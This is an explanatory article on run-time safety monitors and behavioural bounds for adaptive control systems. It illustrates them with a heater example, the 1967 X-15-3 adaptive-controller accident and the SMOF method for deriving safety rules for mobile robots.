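# Run-time safety monitoring and behavioural bounds for adaptive learning controllers in safety-critical systems

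## Basic ideas of adaptive control, hazards and limits

An adaptive controller is a control system that uses data to change its own parameters or rules while it operates. Engineers began to want such controllers in the 1950s for the autopilots of fast aircraft, whose response to the controls varies greatly with speed and altitude. They have since tried them on jet engines, rockets, robots and insulin pumps, where a wrong command can kill somebody. Run-time safety monitoring is one way to address that danger. Designers set limits in advance, called behavioural bounds, on what the controller may do or cause. A separate component, the run-time monitor, checks during operation whether those limits, or the assumptions behind them, still hold. Ideally, the bounds come from a systematic study of what could go wrong.

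### Feedback and adaptation

A house heater is a simple example of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the room temperature, a small computer compares it with the temperature on the dial, and a valve lets in heat in proportion to the shortfall. The room warms, the measurement changes, and the cycle repeats. The heating power is u = K(T_set − T), where K, the gain, is the number of watts the controller supplies for each degree of shortfall. Suppose the house loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 0 °C, the dial is set to 20 °C, and K is 3,800. The temperature settles at 19 °C, where the heat supplied equals the heat lost.

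Now a window breaks and the heat loss doubles to 400 watts per degree. With the same gain, the house settles at 18.1 °C. The loop still works, but its designer chose K for the original heat loss. An adaptive controller would raise K to 7,600 and, in theory, bring the house back to 19 °C.

Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, describe adaptation as a second loop around the ordinary feedback loop. The feedback loop measures a variable, such as temperature, and corrects it. The adaptation loop measures how well the feedback loop is performing, compares that with the performance the designer wanted, and adjusts the controller's parameters. In practice, a third level above these often checks whether conditions are right for adaptation to run.

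The oldest recipe for the second loop is the "MIT rule" of 1958, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write as

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the adjustable parameter, e is the difference between the system's output and that of a reference model of good behaviour, and k sets the speed of learning. The rule changes θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. Engineers call this direct adaptation because it adjusts the controller's parameters directly. An indirect scheme would first estimate the heat loss of the house from recent temperatures and heating power, then compute a suitable K from the estimate. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) points out that in both approaches the controller's structure stays fixed and only its parameters change.

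Delay makes raising the gain dangerous. If a change at the valve takes 20 minutes to reach the sensor, and warming the house by one degree takes 5 megajoules, the loop begins to oscillate with growing amplitude once K exceeds roughly 1.6 times the heat capacity divided by the delay, or about 6,500 watts per degree. The original gain of 3,800 is well below this limit, but the adapted gain of 7,600 exceeds it, so the heater ends up swinging between full power and off. Annaswamy and Fradkov record a similar weakness in the adaptation loop, where the MIT rule can become unstable if parameter adjustment lags far enough behind the error measurement.

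### Why testing covers a frozen controller better

Many controllers learn only during development: engineers train them on data and fix the result before installation, so that they behave in service as they did in the laboratory. Other controllers continue to adapt in service. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats this as the main distinction for safety. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction with the terms "learned" and "learning".

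A frozen controller is the same in flight as it was on the test bench, but testing it is still not easy. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge built from a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjustable numerical weights. The network agreed well with its test data, but engineers still needed a mathematical argument that it would not produce wild readings between the test points. Because the weights would not change again, they could make that argument once.

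Gain scheduling provides some of the benefit of adaptation while keeping the controller fixed at each flight condition. The designer computes a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, and the flight computer looks up the right entry. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains why this was acceptable when learning was not: engineers can test each fixed controller in simulation and in the air. The table fails when the aircraft no longer matches it, for example after damage, and no finite table can cover every kind of damage.

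A controller that learns in service can issue different commands for the same temperature on two different days, because K depends on everything that has happened since installation. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predicting the performance of such a system requires knowing its learning history. There are too many possible histories to test them all. If the weather in each hour falls into one of ten classes, a single day allows 10²⁴ sequences.

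Mathematical proof can in principle cover all of them at once, and from the 1960s onward researchers proved adaptive loops stable, but only for the systems described by their equations. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, it was clear by the early 1980s that these schemes could fail under modest disturbances, or when the real system had fast dynamics that the model left out. Later designs are more robust, but their proofs still hold only under the stated assumptions. Jacklin also warns that adaptive software powerful enough to rescue a damaged aircraft could make a healthy one unflyable if it malfunctioned.

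### Hazards, safety cases and context

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, not the harm itself. For the heater, hazards include a bedroom at 35 °C with an infant asleep in it and water pipes close to freezing. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states, their causes and their consequences before the system goes into use.

Analysts search for hazards in several standard ways. In functional failure analysis, they take each function and work out what follows if it is missing or its output is wrong. In HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to each flow or signal to find deviations that nobody had considered. In STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, they examine each control action for circumstances in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding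 it too long would create a hazard. Applied to the heater, any of these methods would probably reveal the sensor that has fallen behind a cold curtain and keeps triggering the heater. Turning such a finding into a rule that a monitor can check takes further steps, which the case of a mobile robot illustrates.

The results go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, take their definition from a British defence standard, which asks for a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence". They hold that for highly critical uses the evidence must include analysis as well as tests. Rushby (2009) argues in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that safety cases suit adaptive systems in particular because checklist standards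 are likely to do worse where designs change faster than experience accumulates. Checklist standards work well in conservative fields, where each new edition can absorb the lessons of earlier systems.

The weak point is "for a stated use", because every bound assumes an operating context, meaning the environment, the faults and wear, and the current task. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues point out in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* that a change of context can invalidate the bounds. They also separate "unexpected" conditions from "unknown" ones. A window breaking in January is unexpected, but anyone doing a hazard analysis can think of it and prepare for it. Nobody can prepare for an unknown condition in this way, and a bound can protect against it only by luck or by a generous margin.

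### Where a bound can act

The most natural bound is on the state of the plant, meaning the system being controlled. For example, the house must stay below 30 °C. This bound addresses the hazard directly, but it is hard to enforce. A house at 29.5 °C is within the limit, but it may still pass 30 °C after the valve shuts if the radiators are full of hot water.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the safety constraint because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres. A monitor that waits until the constraint is violated therefore intervenes too late. The safe set includes only those states that satisfy the constraint and from which a known control action,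 such as full braking, can still keep the system out of every hazard considered.

A bound can instead limit the size of the command. Capping the heater's power at 6 kilowatts takes one line of code and requires no knowledge of the house, but the same limit can be too high in some conditions and too low in others. In a house that loses 200 watts per degree, 6 kilowatts can hold the interior 30 degrees above the outside air. That keeps the house at 20 °C when it is −10 °C outside, but lets it reach 45 °C if the valve sticks open on a 15 °C spring day. With the broken window, the limit is too low, because the house cannot get above 15 °C when it is 0 °C outside, however well the controller adapts.

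Engineers also limit how fast a command may change. Kurd and colleagues mention a jet engine whose fuel demand is rate-limited to keep the engine from accelerating too quickly. A rate limit reduces sudden spikes from a learning algorithm, but it also slows corrective action. If heater power may fall by no more than 1 kilowatt a minute, shutting down from 6 kilowatts takes at least six minutes.

The last place to set a bound is inside the controller, on its parameters. Keeping K below 5,000 in the example prevents the oscillation that began near 6,500, whatever the learning rule proposes. This bound acts before the controller computes a bad command. It is also the furthest from the hazard, so someone has to show that every permitted K is safe, which depends on the assumed heat capacity and delay. If the sensor slows down with age, 5,000 may no longer be low enough.

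### Monitors and their two errors

A run-time monitor can fail to react to a real danger, or it can intervene when there is none. Moving its threshold reduces one error but increases the other. For example, a heater cut-off set at 24 °C will trip needlessly on sunny afternoons, while one set at 29.9 °C will hardly ever do so but will often trip too late.

Whether false alarms or missed hazards matter more depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, where a needless reopening does almost no harm and a missed passenger is serious, with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. This system takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last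 because the system can't prevent any if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. To find the right moment to intervene, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set the intervention at less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

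Delay reduces the margin between the monitor's threshold and the safety limit. With the valve stuck at 6 kilowatts on that spring day, the house at 29 °C is warming by about 0.04 degrees a minute. It warms by 0.8 degrees during a twenty-minute delay, so a monitor protecting a limit of 30 °C has to act by 29.2 °C. Aircraft allow much less time. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it. At that rate, an aircraft loses about 900 feet during each second of delay. Kurd and colleagues note that late or faulty sensor readings also distort the estimate of risk, so the system may take an unnecessary action or the wrong one.

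### What the system can do next

The mildest response is to clip the command to the nearest permitted value and leave the adaptive controller engaged. This is enough for a brief excursion, but if the controller has learned something false, it will keep issuing commands beyond the limit.

Stopping the learning deals with that more directly, and it can make sense even before anything looks wrong. Landau and colleagues say that adaptation has to stop when the signals entering the plant vary too little to reveal its parameters. After a week of steady temperatures, a heater controller that keeps estimating those parameters is mostly fitting sensor noise. But freezing a controller also preserves its current gain, even if that gain is bad.

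Disengagement goes further and takes control away from the adaptive controller. Control may pass to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. This kind of switching has its own architecture and an industry standard. For the heater, the backup could be a plain thermostat with a fixed gain. Control may instead pass to a person, who needs time and information to take over and may be unavailable, as the unconscious student was.

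A system can also change its objective. If a window is broken and the boiler is weak, the heater's objective might change from maintaining 20 °C to only keeping the pipes from freezing. This can succeed where every other response fails, because sometimes no controller could have met the original objective. It also changes an assumption of the safety case during operation.

Stopping is not among these options because it works only for some machines. A car or a small delivery robot can usually brake and stand still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft needs air moving over its wings to stay up, so it falls if it slows too far. Holding the control surfaces still doesn't help, because nothing would correct the flight path after the next gust. Hobbs and colleagues give the loiter circle as the equivalent of standing still. This is a closed path, clear of terrain, that the aircraft can fly repeatedly,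 but flying it still requires fuel and a working controller. An aircraft's safe fallback therefore needs active control, and it has to work in whatever condition the aircraft is in when the fallback takes over from the adaptive controller. The heater has a milder version of the problem, since switching it off stops overheating but can freeze the pipes in winter.

Four questions bring out how any particular system deals with all this, whether it is a research aircraft or an insulin pump:

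1. Where did the bounds come from: a hazard analysis, flight experience, a calculation, or somebody's judgement?
2. What do they act on: the state of the plant, the size or rate of a command, or the controller's own parameters?
3. What detects that they no longer fit the operating context?
4. What happens then?

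## The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot then fired the rocket and climbed, sometimes to the edge of space, before gliding back to land about 12 minutes later. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller. It broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

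### How the MH-96 adapted

Control surfaces work by deflecting air, so they become less effective as the air thins. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air on the X-15 varied from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. Two of the aircraft handled this range with fixed gains that the pilot could select. The X-15-3 used Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which set its own gains.

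With the MH-96, moving the stick commanded a rate of rotation. The controller passed this command through a simple model of a well-behaved aircraft, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It compared the result with the rate that gyroscopes measured, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces by that amount. A higher gain kept the aircraft closer to the model, but too high a gain made the loop oscillate, as with the heater. Oscillation starts at the critical gain, which is higher in thin air than in thick air.

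The MH-96 did not calculate the critical gain from speed and altitude. It searched for it continuously, as Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explained in 1970. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency where the control loop would first become unstable. A circuit measured the size of that oscillation and compared it with a fixed reference. When the oscillation was smaller than the reference, a motor raised the gain, and when it was larger, the motor lowered the gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), write the signal that drove the gain changer as

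y = |G_f(s) · δ_ad| − k_set

Here δ_ad is the controller's command to the surfaces, G_f is the filter and k_set is the tolerated size of oscillation. A positive y lowers the gain.

This method required the actuators, which move the tail surfaces, to follow commands closely enough that an excessive gain would cause a small ripple at the expected frequency and a lower gain would remove it. Neither effect is guaranteed once an actuator is moving as fast as it can.

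The system did well on its earlier flights. In 65 flights it had only two persistent failures that affected performance. Pilots rated it much the same as fixed gains in thick air, but clearly better in thin air. During re-entry, its higher gain damped out swings before the deceleration built up. With fixed gains, the swings often lasted into a phase where pilots could easily make them worse by trying to correct them by hand.

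The MH-96 also let the pilot use one stick for both the tail surfaces and the reaction controls, small rockets that turned the aircraft where there was too little air for the tail to work. The designers treated high gain as a sign of thin air. To save rocket fuel, the MH-96 armed the rockets automatically when its average gain rose above 90 per cent and disarmed them when the gain fell below 60 per cent.

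### The flight

The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists eight purposes for the flight. One was to use a "traversing probe" in a wingtip pod to measure the shock wave ahead of the aircraft. NASA (2015) traces the accident to the probe's commercial motor. The probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but nobody had tested it for higher ones. A high-voltage part of the motor produced electric arcs in thin air.

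Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, time the events to the second. The X-15-3 left the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the arcing began and disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer that supplied his flight data and for his instruments. With the lights still on, he switched more of his displays to that computer and set his main attitude instrument to a precision mode.

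Electrical noise contains oscillations at many frequencies, including the one that the MH-96's filter let through, so the gain changer repeatedly lowered the gain. When the gain fell below 60 per cent, the system disarmed the reaction controls, although the aircraft was leaving the atmosphere and needed them. No indicator showed Adams that they were disarmed. Thompson and Welsh add that, by bad luck, the rockets had just rearmed each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally.

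While rocking the wings as planned, Adams banked further than intended and the nose began to drift to the right. At the peak of the climb, 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees off course. The Aviationist's *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017) gives the top speed as Mach 5.2. At 10:33:05 Adams took hold of a separate left-hand stick that worked the reaction controls directly, and his inputs turned the nose further from the flight path. Barshi and colleagues find that those inputs made sense for the attitude instrument's normal mode but not for the precision mode it was in. Twenty seconds later ground control told him that he was a little high but in "real good shape".

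As the aircraft descended through 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, at 90 degrees to its path, and it entered a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control slightly lower, at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. Adams held the controls against the spin. After three turns, the aircraft recovered from the spin at about 120,000 feet, which Thompson and Welsh attribute to some combination of control inputs and the aircraft's own stability. It was now upside down and diving at Mach 4.7.

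At 10:34:37, seven seconds after the recovery, the tail surfaces began swinging up and down at their maximum speed, and the aircraft pitched with them. The oscillation did not die away. At 10:34:54, less than five minutes after its release, the X-15-3 broke apart at about 60,000 feet under loads that reached 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

### Why the gain stayed high

During the spin, the aircraft's fast rotation and Adams's large stick movements put strong, slowly varying signals into the MH-96 that exceeded the range its electronics could carry. Suppose a circuit can carry at most 10 units. A ripple of 1 unit on top of a steady signal of 3 comes through intact, varying between 2 and 4. If the steady signal is 15, the total varies between 14 and 16, so the circuit outputs a constant 10 and the ripple is lost. The MH-96's gain changer relied only on the ripple in its signal, so when the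 ripple disappeared, it raised the gain to its maximum.

That gain was harmless in thin air. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, each degree of tail deflection had more effect, so the critical gain dropped. The actual gain should have dropped too, but it stayed high because large commands were still hiding the ripple. Thompson and Welsh could not say whether those commands came from Adams or from the control system.

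Once the gain exceeded the critical value, the oscillation grew until the tail surfaces reached 26 degrees per second, the fastest their actuators could move them. The surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees, which takes about 0.8 seconds each way at that speed. Their motion lagged behind the commands, and the lag reinforced the oscillation. According to NASA's 1971 report, the high gain also meant that even small inputs could saturate the electronics. Saturation kept the gain high, which made further saturation more likely.

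The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces to control pitch and roll, moving them together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. Because both surfaces were already moving at full speed in pitch, Adams had no effective control in roll either.

The same detector made two opposite errors on one flight. It registered noise as the ripple, which lowered the gain when it should have been high, and saturation prevented it from detecting the ripple when the gain should have come down.

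### Limits, checks and fallbacks

The MH-96 had behavioural bounds in the form of upper and lower limits on its own gain. These limits came from a compromise over vibration. The older fixed-gain system had made the tail structure resonate on an early flight, so engineers gave the MH-96 a filter to suppress that frequency. The filter added lag, which caused oscillation, and they got an acceptable balance only by lowering the whole range of permitted gains. Fixed-gain channels running in parallel also guaranteed a minimum gain. But the maximum was the same at every altitude, so a gain that was acceptable at 200,000 feet could be far above the critical value in the denser air of the dive.

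Engineers already knew about the hazard. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) quotes a 1961 NASA report describing a high-gain damper on an F-104A fighter that became useless because its actuator reached its limits of travel and speed. On the X-15 simulator, large commands made the tail surfaces move at their maximum speed, and the aircraft stopped following the pilot. On two earlier flights, the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available tail movement. On one of those flights, a fairly modest pitch command combined with some roll triggered the problem.

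The onboard run-time monitors mainly checked for broken components. One of them disconnected the yaw gyroscope if it measured more than 20 degrees per second, on the assumption that only a failed gyroscope would do so. About ten seconds into the spin, the gyroscope was measuring a real rotation, and the monitor switched off the yaw damping without alerting the pilot. No monitor compared the gain with air density. That check would have needed air measurements, which the MH-96 was designed to do without. Nothing on board warned that the tail was no longer following its commands. Ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended installing one.

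Adams could have overridden the automatic disarming of the rockets, reduced the gain by hand, or disengaged the MH-96. Procedure required him to disengage it when he changed to the left-hand stick, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it then would probably have prevented the oscillation.

NASA's 1971 report gives a low probability of surviving a re-entry from high altitude using the fallback of manual flight without artificial damping. The mechanical linkage that made manual flight possible also contributed to the problem by letting the pilot make commands larger than the electronics could handle. Once the oscillation started, Adams had 17 seconds to recognise a fault that no instrument showed him, while he was upside down and under heavy loads.

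### What the accident teaches

Dydek and colleagues attribute the accident mainly to the adaptive design. They built a computer model of the X-15 from flight data, wind-tunnel measurements and theory, added a reconstruction of the MH-96, and cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80 per cent 80 seconds into the simulated flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the gain changer began a sustained oscillation. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight with the same fault.

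When an actuator reaches its limit, it causes some of the error between the aircraft and the reference model. A controller that learns from this part of the error will adjust its parameters to correct something they did not cause. Their new controller calculates this part from the known limit and learns only from the rest. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) supports this approach with a simulated F-16 whose control loop became unstable when the adaptation rule ignored the limits.

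The simulation shows that a fault of this kind is enough to defeat an MH-96 and that a better design can survive it. It is much weaker evidence about what happened in 1967. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and it fits poorly with Thompson and Welsh's account, in which both tail surfaces were moving symmetrically at the end. The model's control inputs are the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder, so it omits the reaction controls, whose disarming did much of the early damage. An automatic controller replaces the pilot, so the model cannot reproduce a misread instrument, and it did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) makes clear that the new controller handles limits on how far a surface can move. In 1967 the tail had reached a limit on how fast it could move. *Guaranteed Margins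 and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) claims that with modern controllers all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely, which goes well beyond this evidence.

The later NASA reviewers trace the fault from the untested motor through the electrical system, the displays and the radio exchanges. They worked from reconstructed flight data, including a record of the gains, while Dydek and colleagues relied largely on the radio transcript. Barshi and colleagues judge that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. The reviewers also say that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that the controller had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. They explained the oscillation with describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method for finding the conditions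 under which a system with limits will keep oscillating. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, told NASA that designers relying on simulation alone might have missed this case.

Records of this kind can establish the gain and when the controllers spoke, but not what Adams perceived. Popular Science reports that the original investigation counted vertigo as a contributing factor, while Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and find no evidence that vertigo affected him during the climb or the experiments. The judgement that an abort would have saved him is also an expert estimate, made in hindsight.

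Both sides also had an interest in the answer. Boeing supported the work of Dydek and colleagues, who were presenting their own controller. NASA wanted to know which lessons applied to its new Space Launch System rocket, whose adaptive controller reuses the idea of sensing oscillation.

The two accounts best explain different parts of the flight. A controller that allowed for how fast the tail surfaces could move might well have prevented what happened in the last 17 seconds. It would have helped little in the minutes before, when the tail had almost no air to work on and the pilot was steering with rockets, guided by an instrument he had probably misread.

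Thompson and Welsh questioned whether the aircraft had needed adaptive control. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this failure, and fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6. They advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it offered distinct advantages over a simpler one. The X-15's adaptive system did offer such advantages in flight above the atmosphere and in re-entry, the phases in which Adams lost control.

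## Turning hazard analysis into monitor rules for a mobile robot

Engineers knew before 1967 that a high-gain controller could drive an aircraft's actuators to their limits, but no monitor on the X-15 checked for this. SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, sets out the steps for turning a known hazard into a rule that a robot's monitor can apply. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory, developed it for autonomous robots in general, not specifically for those with adaptive controllers. Its rules are supposed to hold whatever the main controller does, which would include whatever it learns.

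In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014) apply the method to a factory robot with a wheeled base and a jointed arm. The robot carries boxes of parts between shelves and work stations in a space it shares with people. It avoids collisions while driving by measuring the distance from its base to any obstacle. That measurement doesn't account for the arm, which could hit someone if it extends beyond the base while the robot is moving.

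### From guide words to an invariant

SMOF begins with a version of HAZOP that Guiochet (2016) adapted to robots in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*. HAZOP began in the process industries, where analysts apply its guide words to temperatures and flows. A robot's tasks have no such obvious list of quantities, so Guiochet has the analyst first describe each task in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. The diagrams record what must be true before, during and after the task, and which messages or physical contacts occur between the robot and people. The analyst then applies the guide words to each of these items.

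One of Guiochet's examples is a robotic walking frame that helps patients stand up. One condition for starting is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and could fall. The task has nine conditions and six guide words apply to each, so there are 54 deviations to consider. For the factory robot, a condition for driving might be that the arm is folded. With the guide word "other than", the robot treats this condition as true when it is false, and drives off with its arm extended.

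The analysis is long but manageable. For the factory robot, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations, found a meaningful interpretation for 152 of them, and identified 28 hazards. Guiochet reports that each of three such studies took less than half a month of one person's time. For the walking frame, the method found every hazard that an earlier expert workshop had identified, and some it had missed, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

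The next step is to restate the hazard as a safety invariant, a condition that must hold at all times to avoid it. The condition may use only variables that the monitor can observe. Here these are the speed of the base, v, and a sensor that reports whether the arm is folded above the base or extended beyond it. With V₀ as the speed limit, the invariant is

arm folded, or v < V₀

The rule leaves out the person who might get hurt, because neither variable shows whether anyone is nearby, so it forbids fast driving with the arm out even in an empty hall. Many hazards cannot be restated at all. In *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, Masson (2019) reports that the analysis of this robot produced 13 invariants and that a monitor could handle seven of them.

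### Margins and warning states

SMOF treats any violation of an invariant as immediate and irreversible harm, and calls states that violate an invariant catastrophic. The monitor has to act earlier, in warning states, from which the robot could reach a catastrophic state in one step. It does not intervene in any other state.

For speed, a warning state is a band just below the limit, and its width is the margin. Masson says that finding the margin takes a worst-case analysis of how the robot moves and how quickly the monitor reacts. Suppose V₀ is 1.0 metre per second, the robot can accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between crossing the threshold and the brakes taking hold. In that time the robot can gain

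0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m/s

so the monitor has to trigger at 0.9 m/s. A ramp that added another 0.5 m/s² would lower the trigger to 0.8 m/s, and a speed sensor that could read 0.05 m/s too low would lower it by that much again.

The arm sensor has only two readings, so there is no "nearly extended" margin in which the monitor can intervene. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* (2012), on which SMOF builds, explains when a margin exists and what to do when it does not. For the arm, the monitor has to prevent extension before it starts.

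Dividing speed into three ranges and the arm's position into two gives six states. With the numbers above, the rules that Machin and colleagues arrive at are:

| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 m/s | Safe: no intervention | Safe: no intervention |
| 0.9 m/s to just under 1.0 m/s | Warning: block the arm | Warning: brake |
| 1.0 m/s or more | Warning: block the arm | Catastrophic |

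The least obvious entry requires a folded arm to stay folded between 0.9 and 1.0 m/s. Extending it would not by itself break the invariant, because the robot is still under the limit. But if the robot is moving at 0.98 m/s and accelerating when the arm extends, its speed could reach 1.08 m/s in the 0.2 seconds the brakes take to work. Braking is only guaranteed to work if it starts as the speed enters the margin.

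### Choosing interventions that leave the robot useful

A monitor that kept the brakes on permanently would satisfy the invariant. To exclude such solutions, SMOF also requires permissiveness, meaning that the robot must still be able to reach the states it might need for its work. Machin and colleagues write both requirements in a logic for branching sequences of events:

- Safety: AG ¬catastrophic. On every path, at every step, the state is not catastrophic.
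- Permissiveness: AG EF s. From every state the robot can get into, some path leads to s. This must hold for every non-catastrophic state s.

A model checker then tests the rules by exploring every sequence of states the model allows. The model starts with every physically possible movement. Speed can stay in its current range or move to a neighbouring one, and the arm can fold or extend at any time. An intervention removes some of these movements. For example, braking removes increases in speed, and blocking the arm removes the change from folded to extended.

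The designer can build the rules one at a time. The model checker finds a path to the catastrophic state, the designer chooses a warning state on that path, and the program lists the interventions that would block it. For the robot arm, three rounds blocked every path. An automatic search found three sets of rules, and Machin and colleagues chose the one that restricted the robot least. Its only drawback is that the robot cannot remain between 0.9 and 1.0 m/s with its arm out, because the brakes slow it down.

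Masson shows that a monitor that can only brake must do so whenever the speed enters the margin, even with the arm folded, because the arm might extend at any moment. The robot can then never go faster than 1.0 m/s, and the permissiveness test fails. Adding the arm block solves the problem, but it means building another actuator or making an existing one reliable enough for a safety function. Masson also questions whether the requirement was reasonable, since brakes alone are enough if the robot can do its job without exceeding 1.0 m/s.

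The designer repeats this work for each invariant and then merges the results to check for conflicts, such as one rule braking the robot while another accelerates it.

### Rules that the robots could not enforce

The same factory robot can carry boxes on its base, where they may slide off if it drives too fast. An invariant to prevent this would lower the speed limit whenever a box is present. Machin and colleagues found no acceptable rules for this invariant because the monitor could not control when a box arrived. Someone might load one while the robot was already moving fast, so the monitor would have to enforce the lower limit all the time. They then assumed that only the robot's own arm loads boxes, which let the monitor use the state of the gripper as advance notice. With this assumption, the automatic search returned 32 sets of rules, none of which covers a worker who ignores the instructions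 and puts a box on the base by hand.

Another invariant required that the gripper not tilt an open box too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not prevent the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The industrial partner said that parts falling in the storage area would drop from a low height and do little harm, so the designers first weakened the invariant to apply only outside that area. Masson reports that a later version let the monitor lock the gripper, which made the original invariant enforceable.

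The French company Sterela supplied a harder case, a robot that drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lights. Analysts considered 1,623 deviations and found ten serious hazards, but the monitor could address only four of them. Operating rules had to deal with most of the others, including the danger of a runway being open to aircraft while the robot was on it.

One of the four hazards was that the robot might block a runway during an emergency landing. The first plan, to have the robot drive itself away, would have required trustworthy navigation, sensors, motors and battery readings, but battery charge cannot be measured precisely. The analysts settled for ensuring that the operator always knew where the robot was, so that someone could fetch it. The monitor's rule was then to stop the robot as soon as communication was lost. The monitor can enforce this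 rule, but clearing the runway now depends on a person getting there in time.

Collisions caused the most trouble. The robot's light sensor sticks out to one side and has to pass 15 to 20 centimetres above each lamp, yet the robot must stay away from people and vehicles. Its two laser scanners could not distinguish a low lamp from a standing person, so the designers had to add a third scanner and an intervention that stops the robot from turning towards the lamps. A simplified model with one obstacle had 16 warning states, and the search found a solution. A more realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states, and the full search could not finish in a reasonable time. A faster search ended after four minutes without finding a solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, following the simple case, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive.

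LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists a third application, a Kuhn robot that feeds livestock, and says that failed searches often result from the strict permissiveness requirement. The evidence from the Kuka and Sterela robots concerns design-stage models. It shows that the method can expose a missing sensor or actuator before anyone builds the robot, but it includes no rates of accidents prevented or false alarms in service.

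### Monitoring causes with STPA

SMOF places its monitor at the last point before harm, where it checks the robot's physical state. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, instead place monitors where a fault would begin. Their example is a car's automatic emergency braking. They use STPA to list unsafe control actions, such as a braking command that comes too late. They trace each one to possible causes in the input data, the communication network or the control software, and write a rule for a monitor at that location.

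In one scenario, the braking controller applies the brakes but fails to report this to the speed controller, which keeps the throttle open. The corresponding rule is that the reported braking status must not be zero whenever the car decelerates by more than a set amount. Gautham and colleagues injected this fault into a simulation. After four seconds, the gap to the object ahead had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The monitor on the braking controller detected the fault well before that. Monitors on the network and the speed controller detected nothing, because both were working correctly with the wrong information.

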